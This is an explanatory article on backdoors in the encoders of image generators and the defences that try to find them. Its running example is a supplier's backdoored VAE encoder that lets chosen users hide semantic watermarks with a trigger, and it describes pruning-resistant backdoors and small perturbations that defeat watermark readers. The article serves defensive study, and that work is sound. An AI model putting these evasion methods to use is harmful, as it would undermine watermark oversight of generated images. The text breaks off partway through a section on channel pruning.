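# Detecting backdoors in the encoders of image generators: what defences examine and what they miss

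## What is a backdoor in an image generator's encoder, and what can a defender see?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, character or phrase the attacker chose beforehand. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Work on image generators came later. Generators are more complicated because each one combines several networks, any of which can carry a backdoor. One of these networks is not used when people generate images.

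Image generators are usually latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, which remove noise from a compressed representation and then decode the result into an image. They contain two encoders. The text encoder turns a prompt into the vectors that steer generation. The VAE (variational autoencoder) encoder compresses an image into a latent, the array of numbers on which the diffusion part works. Developers train it together with a decoder so that the decoder can restore what the encoder compressed. The effects of a backdoor in the text encoder can be visible in generated images if someone types the trigger, but those of a backdoor in the VAE encoder cannot be visible in images generated from text.

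### From prompt to picture

Hugging Face's guide *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) describes the components of an early version of Stable Diffusion. A 512 × 512 colour image contains 3 × 512 × 512 = 786,432 numbers. The matching latent has four channels of 64 × 64, so it contains 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses latents of the same size, while Flux uses sixteen channels.

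Generation then goes like this:

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into an array of 77 × 768 numbers. Stable Diffusion's makers took this network ready-made from CLIP, an earlier model that matches images with captions.
2. A random number generator fills a 4 × 64 × 64 array with Gaussian noise. This is the starting latent.
3. The denoiser, a network of the U-Net type in Stable Diffusion, predicts how much of the latent is noise, with the text vectors as guidance. A sampler uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the two repeat this about 50 times.
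4. The VAE decoder converts the clean latent into pixels.

The arithmetic of the third step matters later, because a watermark reader runs it backwards. Let z(t) be the latent at step t, n the noise that the denoiser predicts in it, and a(t) a number between 0 and 1 that the noise schedule fixes for each step, small when the latent is mostly noise. DDIM, a common sampler, first estimates the finished latent:

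ẑ = (z(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · n) / √a(t)

Then it mixes some of the predicted noise back in, a little less than before:

z(t−1) = √a(t−1) · ẑ + √(1 − a(t−1)) · n

DDIM adds no fresh randomness along the way, so the prompt and the starting noise fix the whole path and therefore the picture.

The four steps don't use the VAE encoder. It was used during training to compress images into the latents that the denoiser was trained on. After training, as Hugging Face puts it, "we only need the VAE decoder". Replacing the encoder with a different one, or with random numbers, would not change a single pixel of the image produced from a given prompt and starting noise. An auditor therefore can't learn anything about the encoder by inspecting images generated this way, however many there are.

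Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, give this asymmetry as their reason for studying the encoder as a target. They built a backdoored VAE encoder and tried seventeen defences on it.

### Where the VAE encoder does run

The encoder is used whenever the process starts from an existing picture. Image editing is the everyday case, since the software has to turn the user's photograph into a latent before the denoiser can work on it. Security researchers have taken an interest in another case, the reading of semantic watermarks.

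A semantic watermark is placed in the starting noise of a generated image, whereas most watermarking methods slightly alter the pixels of the finished picture. The provider chooses the noise in step 2 so that it still looks random but carries a pattern the provider can recognise with a secret key. The denoiser and the decoder then work as usual. The pattern ends up spread over the whole composition of the image, which makes it hard to remove by editing pixels.

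To read the watermark, the provider has to recover the starting noise from the image. *IRIS* (2026), a paper on protecting such watermarks against forgery, describes the standard method. The VAE encoder maps the image to an estimate of the clean latent. The provider then runs the sampler's updates in reverse, towards more noise, usually with an empty prompt because nobody knows what the user typed. This gives an estimate of the starting noise, which the provider checks for the pattern. Recovering the noise this way is called inversion. *Reject and Report* (2026), another paper on forgery, points out that anyone can do it with a substitute diffusion model, and that the key is used only when the detector tests the recovered noise.

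Three schemes recur in the tests of backdoored encoders. They differ in what they write into the noise.

Tree-Ring, the oldest of these watermarks, applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the noise's grid of numbers as a sum of waves. It then writes a fixed pattern into a set of concentric rings among the wave coefficients. The watermark reader applies the same transform to the recovered noise and measures how far the rings are from the stored pattern. If the distance is below a threshold, the image counts as watermarked.

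Gaussian Shading stores a message in the signs of the numbers in Gaussian noise. Each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its sign can hold one bit without changing the distribution. The scheme repeats the message many times, encrypts the result so that it looks random, and draws a positive or negative number for each bit. In the configuration that Liu and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion, 64 copies of a 256-bit message fill the 16,384 positions exactly. The reader takes the signs of the recovered noise, decrypts them, and sets each bit to the majority value among its 64 copies.

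Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) introduced the PRC watermark in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. It also sets the signs and leaves the magnitudes random, but the signs come from a pseudorandom error-correcting code (hence PRC), a cryptographic construction whose codewords nobody can distinguish from random strings without the key. The detector gives more weight to large values because, as *PGID* (2026) explains, they are a more reliable sign of the watermark. Gunn and colleagues tested the secrecy by training an image classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 plain images. It did no better than chance on new images, though it learned to detect every other scheme they tried. They add that their practical settings fall short of what the formal proof requires, so the guarantee is heuristic.

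All three schemes tolerate damage. In Gaussian Shading, the majority vote on a bit is correct as long as fewer than half of its 64 copies have the wrong sign, so the message can be recovered even if compression flips many signs. This redundancy was designed for accidental damage to the image. It offers no protection if the encoder returns a systematically wrong latent at the start, because every later step of the inversion depends on that latent. A good watermark is invisible without the key, so nothing else in the picture would show that a result of "no watermark found" is wrong.

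In the scenario Liu and colleagues have in mind, a supplier could use this to meet a legal duty to watermark while letting certain users evade detection. The generated images carry watermarks, which the official reader detects in ordinary tests. The supplier gives these users the trigger, and when they add it to their images, the reader no longer detects the watermark.

The reader need not rely entirely on the encoder. The goal is to find the latent that the decoder would turn into the given image, and the encoder is a fast way to approximate it. Gunn and colleagues mention an inversion method that starts from the encoder's estimate and adjusts it until the decoder's output matches the image. They report that this adjustment significantly reduces the recovery error. However, the method still starts from the encoder's estimate and is meant to improve accuracy, so it may not undo a backdoor.

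### A backdoor without a target class

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard classifier backdoor, in which any image with the trigger gets a label of the attacker's choosing. Its example is a small patch that makes a network classify any picture containing it as "stop". Many defences were developed against this kind of backdoor, and they rely on the label. A classifier with ten categories has ten possible targets, so a defender can check each one for a suspiciously easy way to push all images into that category.

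An encoder outputs 16,384 numbers rather than a category, and none of those numbers means "stop" or anything else by itself. An attacker who wants to hide a watermark can use any latent from which the watermark reader fails to recover the pattern. Even counting only the combinations of positive and negative signs, there are 2 to the power of 16,384 possible outputs, so a defender cannot check every possible target. A defence that needs a target class must therefore be redesigned around some other quantity before it can run on an encoder.

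This difficulty predates semantic watermarks. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on autoencoders, the family that includes the VAE. They used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The trigger was a coloured square in a corner. The autoencoder compressed and restored clean images normally, but when the square was present, it returned either a fixed image or the inverse of the input, depending on the version of the attack. The attack still had a target of a sort, but it was an image or a rule for transforming images rather than a classifier's label.

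In their experiments, the backdoor barely disturbed normal use. On the faces, the mean squared error between a clean image and its restored copy was 0.0031, only 0.00042 more than for an autoencoder without a backdoor. For triggered faces, the error between the output and the intended inverse was 0.0036, so the hidden function worked almost as well as the official one. The increase of 0.00042 is negligible to the human eye, but it is about 16 per cent of the clean model's error. A defender who had the clean model could measure that difference, but somebody who received only the backdoored autoencoder would have had no way of knowing that 0.0031 was high.

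In these experiments, the whole autoencoder carried the backdoor, and the effect was visible in its output image. When a VAE encoder feeds a watermark reader, the effect is in the latent, and people see only the reader's yes-or-no result.

In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch stamped on the output, an extra object, a replaced object and a changed style. They say that defences for classifiers do not transfer directly, because diffusion models work differently and the targets are more varied. The benchmark covers nine attacks and four defences, which suggests that attacks had received more work by then. All five targets could be noticed in a generated picture. The list does not include watermark evasion through the VAE encoder.

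### What the defender has to work with

The defender in the study by Liu and colleagues is a trusted third party, such as a government regulator or a platform that hosts models. It has every weight of the denoiser, the VAE and the text encoder, knows which watermarking scheme the supplier uses, and may run any test on the networks. Security researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, the defender could only submit images and see the outputs.

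White-box access favours the defender, which makes negative results more informative. A defence that fails with access to all the weights is unlikely to do better through a web form. With the generator and the watermark key, a defender can also make as many clean watermarked images as they like and check that the reader recognises them.

This defender does not know the trigger and has no image known to contain it. That is a severe handicap, because the backdoor is designed so that clean images do not activate it.

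The defender may or may not have a reference encoder, meaning one that they trust and can compare with the suspect one. For the older Stable Diffusion models a reference is easy to come by. Two widely used variants of the VAE, ft-EMA and ft-MSE, are public, and according to the model card *sd vae ft mse* on Hugging Face, their developers fine-tuned only the decoder in order to keep them compatible with existing models. Their encoders should therefore be the original one, number for number. A supplier who claims to ship that encoder is making a claim that a defender can check directly. (By the same token, the two files do not amount to two independent encoders, whatever their names suggest.)

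A newly trained VAE is harder to check. The developers of SDXL, a larger successor of the early Stable Diffusion models, and of Flux each trained theirs from scratch. When a company trains a new encoder for a closed product, the only copy is the suspect one. The defender can train another encoder for comparison, but two encoders trained without a backdoor also differ, so a difference alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

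A defender in this position can examine three spaces. The input space contains the images or prompts that go into the network, the parameter space contains its weights, and the latent space contains its internal representations. For a VAE encoder, the latent space mainly means the latents it returns, but it also includes the values inside its layers. A trigger might leave unusual frequencies in an image, a backdoor might be concentrated in a few odd weights, and triggered images might be encoded in a region of the latent space that contains no clean ones. Each of these is a guess about how backdoors behave, and a defence built on it works only as long as the guess holds.

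A defence's goal is separate from what it examines. Input detection checks whether a given image or prompt carries a trigger. It runs while the system is in use and can succeed only when a triggered input arrives. Model detection checks whether a network has a backdoor, ideally before anyone deploys it, so the defender must usually decide without having seen a triggered input. Removal erases the backdoor, for example by deleting suspicious weights or training the network further on clean data. It can be applied to every model as a precaution, without first detecting a backdoor, but it may damage the network's normal function. Abbasi and colleagues add certification, a mathematical guarantee that no trigger from a restricted family, such as small patches, can have an effect.

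Most combinations of where defenders look and what they judge are possible. In the latent space, for example, they can judge inputs by grouping images according to the encoder's internal values, or judge whole encoders by classifying them according to the latents they return. Other measures leave the backdoor in place and try to disrupt the trigger, for instance by compressing each image before the encoder receives it.

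### Two rates, and how they mislead

Tests of watermark readers use two main measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of trigger-free watermarked images that the reader recognises as watermarked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of watermarked images with the trigger in which the reader fails to find the watermark.

Suppose an examiner generates 1,000 watermarked images and the reader recognises 940. The TPR is 94 per cent. If somebody who knows the trigger then adds it to the same images and the reader recognises only 50, the ASR is 95 per cent. The examiner also needs to measure the false positive rate, because a reader that called every image watermarked would have a perfect TPR. If the reader flags two of 1,000 images that never had a watermark, the false positive rate is 0.2 per cent.

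In this example, even an encoder with no backdoor would have an ASR of around 6 per cent, because the reader missed 60 images before any trigger was involved and would probably miss most of them again. A defence that removed the backdoor completely would therefore leave the TPR at 94 per cent and lower the ASR only to about 6 per cent.

The opposite error, concluding that a backdoor survived when it was removed, is easier to make. Suppose retraining damages the encoder so badly that the reader now recognises only 100 of the 1,000 clean images. The TPR has dropped to 10 per cent, and the ASR will be near 90 per cent even if the retraining removed the backdoor completely, because the reader fails on nearly every image. This confusion is less likely with a classifier, because an attack succeeds only if the image receives the attacker's label, and a broken classifier would spread its mistakes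 over many labels. For an encoder without a target class, every failure counts as a successful attack. An ASR that stays high after a defence is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the TPR has stayed high too.

A trigger detector's true positive rate (TPR) measures how many triggered inputs it catches, while a watermark test's TPR measures how many watermarks it finds. A backdoor can still work when the watermark TPR is high. A real defender can measure the watermark TPR but not the attack success rate (ASR), because computing the ASR requires the trigger. The ASR is therefore available only in studies where the researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

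## How do defences that examine the input work?

Input-space defences take one of three approaches. The first alters every image to try to break any trigger. The second alters one image many times and checks whether the output stays suspiciously stable. The third, trigger inversion, searches for a pattern that would activate a backdoor. It needs no triggered image, so an auditor can run it before deployment.

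### Disturbing the image

If the trigger is more fragile than the image's content, a defence can change every image just enough to break the trigger while leaving the picture usable.

The common disturbances damage different kinds of pattern. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each pixel value, which can hide a faint pattern. JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave. It usually rounds the finest waves most coarsely, so it damages fine texture first. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again averages neighbouring pixels, which damages patterns that depend on exact pixel values. All three have little effect on a plain coloured square in a corner, like the trigger that Salem and colleagues used on autoencoders.

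Diffusion-based purification is more drastic. DiffPure, a well-known version, mixes the image x with Gaussian noise n:

x(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · n

Here a(t) is the noise-schedule number from the sampling formulas above. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. It learned from ordinary pictures, so it should fill in ordinary detail where the noise has covered the trigger. For pixel values between −1 and 1, a(t) = 0.9 keeps 95 per cent of each value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. That would swamp a change of a few hundredths, but also the picture's own fine texture. (The purifier is a diffusion model too, so the defender has to trust that one as well.)

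Some triggers are part of the image's content, so they are as robust as the rest of it. Compression strong enough to remove a pair of glasses from a portrait, for example, would also ruin the portrait. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists glasses, reflections and slight geometric warps among the triggers researchers have tried on classifiers.

Reading a watermark tolerates less damage to the image than classification does, because it requires an accurate latent. When Liu and colleagues applied DiffPure to images with the PRC watermark, the reader detected the watermark in 87 per cent of the clean ones after five denoising steps and 53 per cent after fifteen. Adding noise to a picture and removing it again is also a known attack on watermarks, so a defender who purifies every image is in effect running a mild version of that attack on their own system. In the same paper, a "regeneration"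 attack of this kind, which needs no backdoor, hid the watermark in 38 of 100 images.

A defender can also use a disturbance as a detector by comparing the results before and after it. Suppose the watermark reader finds no watermark in an image but finds one after the defender compresses it. Compression doesn't create watermarks, so the image is suspicious, although borderline cases will occasionally behave this way by chance.

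### Checking whether the output stays too stable

STRIP, an early detector for classifiers, relies on triggers that still work when the image is altered. It overlays the incoming image with many clean images, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each blend. If the incoming image is clean, each blend mixes two ordinary pictures, and the classifier spreads its probabilities over several classes. If the image carries a trigger that survives blending, the classifier still gives the attacker's label a high probability, whatever the other picture shows.

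STRIP measures this confidence by the entropy of the class probabilities p(i):

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

With ten equally likely classes, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If one class has a probability of 99 per cent and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.11 bits. The defender averages the entropy over all blends and rejects any image whose average is below a threshold set using clean images.

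For a classifier, STRIP and image disturbance complement each other in theory, because a trigger that survives alteration should keep the output stable enough for STRIP to detect, while one that doesn't is easy to break. In practice, blending and compression damage images differently, so a trigger may survive one and not the other. Abbasi and colleagues warn that input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, and triggers that withstand transformations can circumvent such run-time defences. They also mention false positives and delay. The delay would be considerable for a watermark reader that takes 50 steps to recover the noise, since testing 100 blends of a single image would require 5,000 runs of the denoiser.

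PatchProcessing applies a related idea to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and are common image encoders. It drops or shuffles some of the patches and uses the change in the prediction to judge whether the input contains a trigger. An encoder without a classifier makes no such prediction, so the defender has to measure something else, most obviously how similar the latents of the altered copies are.

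Similarity is a reasonable substitute when the backdoor sends all triggered images to nearly the same embedding, because disturbed copies of a triggered image should then stay close together. But a backdoor that hides watermarks can produce latents that vary with the picture as much as clean ones do, in which case their similarity is not unusual. The watermark reader would consistently return "no watermark" for disturbed copies of a triggered image, but it would probably do so just as consistently for copies of a clean watermarked image, since overlaying another picture tends to destroy the watermark.

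### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the model instead of an incoming image. Neural Cleanse is the standard example for classifiers. For each class, it estimates the smallest change that would make the classifier assign images from all other classes to that class (*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, 2022). The assumption is that a backdoor makes this change much smaller for the attacker's target class. Getting a classifier to label a ship as a truck normally requires changing much of the picture, but a small patch is enough if "truck" is the target.

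A candidate trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel position. Applying it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The image stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The search adjusts the mask and the pattern until the classifier assigns the chosen class to nearly all of a set of clean images, while keeping the trigger's size, measured as the sum of the mask values, small.

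Neural Cleanse then checks whether one class needs a much smaller trigger than the others. For example, in a classifier with ten classes, the search might return triggers of size 57 to 63 for nine classes and 12 for the tenth.

1. The median size is 60.
2. The distances from the median are 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 48. Their median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1.5.
3. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. The result is 2.22.
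4. The smallest trigger is 48 away from the median, so its anomaly index is 48 / (1.4826 × 1.5) = 21.6.

The usual threshold is 2, so the defender concludes that the classifier has a backdoor and that the last class is its target. Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely moves them. The small trigger would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation, and the same class would score only about 3.

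The index measures how unusual a class's trigger size is compared with those of the other classes, regardless of how large the trigger is. If the last class had needed a trigger of size 55 instead of 12, its index would have been 2.2, and the defender would have raised an alarm over a trigger that is hardly a shortcut. If the trigger sizes of clean classifiers followed a normal distribution, the smallest of ten would be more than two standard deviations below the mean about one time in five.

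Neural Cleanse's search also makes mistakes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can find a trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody poisoned. In one CIFAR-10 case, the reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane, so the classifier's label, "airplane", was arguably correct. The search can also get stuck at a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

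Some backdoors don't produce an outlier. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) applied a similar rule to pairs of classes on CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 7. The rule detected most of the attacks in the test but missed those based on warping the image, because the estimated triggers were small for both clean and backdoored pairs.

### An encoder has no classes to compare

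Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, then compares the triggers' sizes. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that an encoder has no labels for such a scanner to go through.

Suppose the defender finds another goal for the search and obtains a single trigger of size 12. The median is then also 12, so the trigger's distance from the median and the MAD are both 0, and the anomaly index is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A size of 12 stood out in the earlier example only because nine other classes needed about 60. For an encoder, the defender would have to learn from other encoders what size is normal. DECREE, a detector built by Feng and colleagues, searches instead for a trigger that makes the embeddings of different images similar, so it belongs with the defences that examine the latent space.

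### Scanning the classifiers built on an encoder

Many image encoders serve as a base for classifiers. A developer runs labelled images through a ready-made encoder and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. This classifier does have classes, so a defender could scan it with Neural Cleanse and draw conclusions about the encoder.

Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoor gave triggered images nearly the same embedding as a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They built three classifiers on the encoder, one each for SVHN, the everyday objects in STL-10 and the traffic signs in GTSRB. They scanned these classifiers with Neural Cleanse and ABS. ABS also reconstructs triggers, but it scores a classifier by how often the reconstructed trigger succeeds.

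| Downstream task | Contains the attacker's target? | Neural Cleanse index (threshold 2) | ABS score (threshold 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor only in the task that contained the target, and Neural Cleanse only narrowly. A defender doesn't know the target, so they would have to guess which of many possible downstream tasks the attacker chose and get labelled data for it. Training and scanning the SVHN classifier took about an hour, which is acceptable for one task but too long to repeat for an open-ended list of tasks.

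The results for STL-10 and GTSRB are a little surprising. If all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, any classifier built on that encoder should give nearly all of them the same label, even if it has no class for the digit one. A shortcut to some class should therefore exist, and Neural Cleanse may have missed it.

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) report a more complete failure. They also trained their encoder on CIFAR-10 and used the same three downstream tasks, but their attacker had targeted a class in each task. The anomaly indices were 1.940 for GTSRB, 1.340 for SVHN and 1.251 for STL-10, all below 2. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of triggered images. The conditions favoured detection, because each scan examined a task the attacker had targeted, used that task's test images as clean data, and ran the public implementation with the recommended settings.

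The STL-10 score of 1.25 is what one might expect from a classifier with no backdoor, because the smallest of ten sizes drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the middle. The GTSRB score came close to the threshold, but lowering the threshold enough to catch all three would also flag many clean classifiers.

SVHN was the attacker's target in both papers, yet it scored 2.18 in one and 1.340 in the other, so a defender can't rely on the scan even with the right downstream task. The scan also can't be used when an encoder works without a separate classifier. Feng and colleagues note that this is the case when CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of several captions.

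### Trigger inversion in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no classes either, but researchers have adapted trigger inversion to backdoors in the denoiser. In these attacks, the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, and the denoiser turns any noise containing it into the attacker's image. The search for the trigger can exploit the fact that different noises containing it lead to the same image.

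*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) describes two methods of this kind, Elijah and TERD. Elijah searches for a pattern that causes a characteristic shift in the denoiser's output at the first denoising step. It then generates images with the recovered pattern and treats the model as backdoored if the images are very similar to one another and vary little from pixel to pixel. TERD compares the denoiser's results for two different noises that carry the same candidate pattern. It uses the candidate to generate a likely target image, and uses that image to improve the candidate.

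TERD's decision rule compares the suspect model with clean models, since there are no classes to compare. Inversion on a clean model tends to produce a pattern that is almost entirely zero. The defender runs inversion on several clean models, measures how far each recovered pattern departs from ordinary Gaussian noise, and uses those measurements to set a threshold. The defender therefore needs clean models similar enough to the suspect one, which are easy to find for small research models and hard to find for a new commercial one.

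Truong and Le compared both methods with their own, PureDiffusion, which uses many denoising steps, while Elijah uses only the first. They tested 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, mostly with the small CIFAR-10 images. The default triggers were simple shapes such as a white or grey box and a small stop sign. The difficult triggers, which Truong and Le chose themselves, included a larger stop sign and warning signs. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

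| Attack on the denoiser | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | default | 89.1 | 96.2 | 100 |
| BadDiffusion | difficult | 25.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 |
| TrojDiff | default | 43.2 | 92.5 | 100 |
| TrojDiff | difficult | 15.9 | 65.5 | 98.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | default | 11.5 | 88.9 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion | difficult | 8.2 | 5.8 | 76.2 |

TERD performed well until the trigger's shape changed, and then it missed most of the backdoors in two of the three attacks. It rarely flagged clean models as backdoored, but Elijah often did. With the difficult BadDiffusion triggers, Elijah flagged about half of the clean models and only a quarter of the backdoored ones, which is worse than random guessing. Both methods also performed poorly when only about 10 per cent of the training examples carried the trigger.

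These numbers come from PureDiffusion's own developers, who picked triggers to be hard for the existing methods, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The sharp drop for Elijah and TERD is easier to believe, because it shows how much a method can depend on the triggers its developers had in mind.

PureDiffusion relies on similar guesses when it decides whether a model is backdoored. One test flags a model if images generated from ordinary noise differ from one another at least five times as much as images generated with the recovered pattern. The other test, taken from TERD, examines the recovered pattern itself. When an attack had several target images, comparing the images caught only 52 per cent of the backdoored models, while examining the pattern caught 97 per cent. For invisible triggers, comparing the images caught 97 per cent and examining the pattern caught 24 per cent. Flagging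 a model when either test was positive caught at least 97 per cent in both situations.

An inversion method needs to find any pattern that exposes the hidden behaviour, not necessarily the attacker's exact trigger. In nearly half of Truong and Le's scenarios, the recovered pattern activated the backdoor more reliably than the original trigger did. Inversion can still fail, however. When the trigger was the large stop sign, neither Elijah nor TERD found any pattern that made one type of diffusion model produce the target image, a pink hat.

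All of this concerns the denoiser. Truong and Le exclude attacks on other components, such as text encoders. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists trigger inversion under diffusion models that generate images without a prompt, while for those that take prompts it lists defences that examine attention maps or neuron activations.

### What a search on a VAE encoder would need

A VAE encoder runs once per image and has no denoising steps to compare, so Elijah and TERD cannot be applied to it as they stand. The closest equivalent to a downstream classifier is the watermark reader, which outputs "watermark" or "no watermark". A defender could search for the smallest pattern that produces each output, but the outlier rule could not flag either one. Suppose the two pattern sizes are 40 and 8. The median is 24 and both sizes are 16 away from it, so the MAD is 16 and the index is 16 / (1.4826 × 16) = 0.67.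 Any two unequal sizes give the same index, so with two classes it can never reach the rule's threshold of 2.

Comparing the suspect encoder with a trusted one would make more sense. If a much smaller pattern hides watermarks from the suspect encoder than from the trusted one, that is evidence of a shortcut. The defender should require one pattern to work on many images, because small changes tailored to a single image can defeat even a watermark reader that has no backdoor. In the comparison of removal attacks by Liu and colleagues, one such method hid the watermark from the reader in 80 of 100 images while changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Their seventeen defences include neither STRIP nor trigger inversion, so it is still unknown whether a search of this kind would find their backdoor.

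## How do defences that examine the weights work?

Parameter-space defences look for the part of the network that carries the backdoor. Most rely on the assumption that a backdoor depends on a few neurons or channels with an unusually strong influence on the output. (A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer computes from an image. Papers on this subject often call channels neurons.) If the assumption is correct, a defender can delete or retrain those channels and leave the rest of the network mostly unchanged.

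In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest. This measurement requires knowing the trigger, so a defender has to identify the same channels indirectly.

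The methods below are meant to remove backdoors. They produce a repaired network but don't show whether the original had a backdoor, so a regulator who wants to know if a supplier cheated needs another method too.

### Fine-pruning: deleting what clean images don't use

Pruning a channel means setting its weights to zero. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the observation that triggers tend to activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Their defence has four steps:

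1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average.
3. Measure the accuracy on clean inputs after each deletion, and stop when it falls below a limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little further on clean data.

The defender usually starts by deleting neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. Next, the defender deletes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls. After that, the defender starts to delete neurons that are needed to process clean inputs.

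The researchers tested this on models that recognise faces, spoken digits or traffic signs. When accuracy was allowed to fall by no more than about 4 percentage points, pruning without the final fine-tuning cut the ASR from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 for speech and from 98 to 35 for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after pruning had removed 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons. A defender can't measure the ASR, so they wouldn't know when they had reached that point.

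The same paper presents an attack that defeats pruning. In the attacked networks, clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, so deleting the dormant ones does not remove the backdoor. In the test on faces, pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs to below 23 per cent before it disabled the backdoor.

Fine-tuning helps against that attack because clean images now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training can change them. It's less reliable against an ordinary backdoor because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't change neurons that no training image activates. The defence therefore combines the two. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

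| Task | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | built to resist pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | built to resist pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

For faces, both defences reduced the ASR to zero against either backdoor.

The traffic-sign attack is the closest of the three to watermark evasion, because it had no target label and any wrong answer counted as a success. It was also the hardest to remove. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg defined its success rate as

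ASR = 1 − (accuracy with trigger) / (accuracy without trigger)

The division would also help in watermark tests, where a damaged encoder can look like a surviving backdoor. Suppose that after a defence, the watermark reader recognises only 100 of 1,000 clean watermarked images, and 98 of the same images when the trigger is added. The plain ASR is 90.2 per cent, but the corrected ASR is 1 − 98/100 = 2 per cent, so the trigger itself has almost no effect.

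### Adversarial neuron pruning: disturbing the weights

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (the constant it adds to its input) by 1 + ξ. They chose δ and ξ, within a limit of ±ε, to maximise the network's errors on clean images.

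They did this to one clean classifier and two backdoored ones. With the same limit, the backdoored classifiers made more errors, and most of the wrong answers were the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons, whose outputs are close to zero on clean images but which activate when their weights and biases are increased modestly.

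ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights w. It then chooses the masks to minimise

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where b stands for the biases, L is the classification loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are) on clean images, and the maximum is over all permitted disturbances. The first term keeps the classifier accurate. The second keeps it accurate even under the worst disturbance, which pushes down the masks of sensitive neurons. The number α sets the balance between them. At the end, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold.

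The method needs little data because there are few masks to learn. ResNet-18, the classifier in these tests, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean images, ANP brought the ASR below 4 per cent for all six attacks that Wu and Wang tried, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points.

### Channel Lipschitz pruning: finding outliers without data

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the weights alone. It assumes that a channel which reacts to a small trigger must be able to amplify small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this. It is the smallest number C for which

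‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If a channel computes 3p + 4q from two inputs p and q, its constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a change of length 1 in the inputs can change the output by at most 5.

For a channel deep in the network, the exact constant is hard to compute, but there is a simple upper bound. The defender multiplies the channel's own largest amplification by the largest amplification of each earlier layer. All channels in a layer share the earlier factors, so the defender can ignore these and compare only the channels' own values. CLP then deletes every channel whose value exceeds

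threshold = mean + u × standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over that layer.

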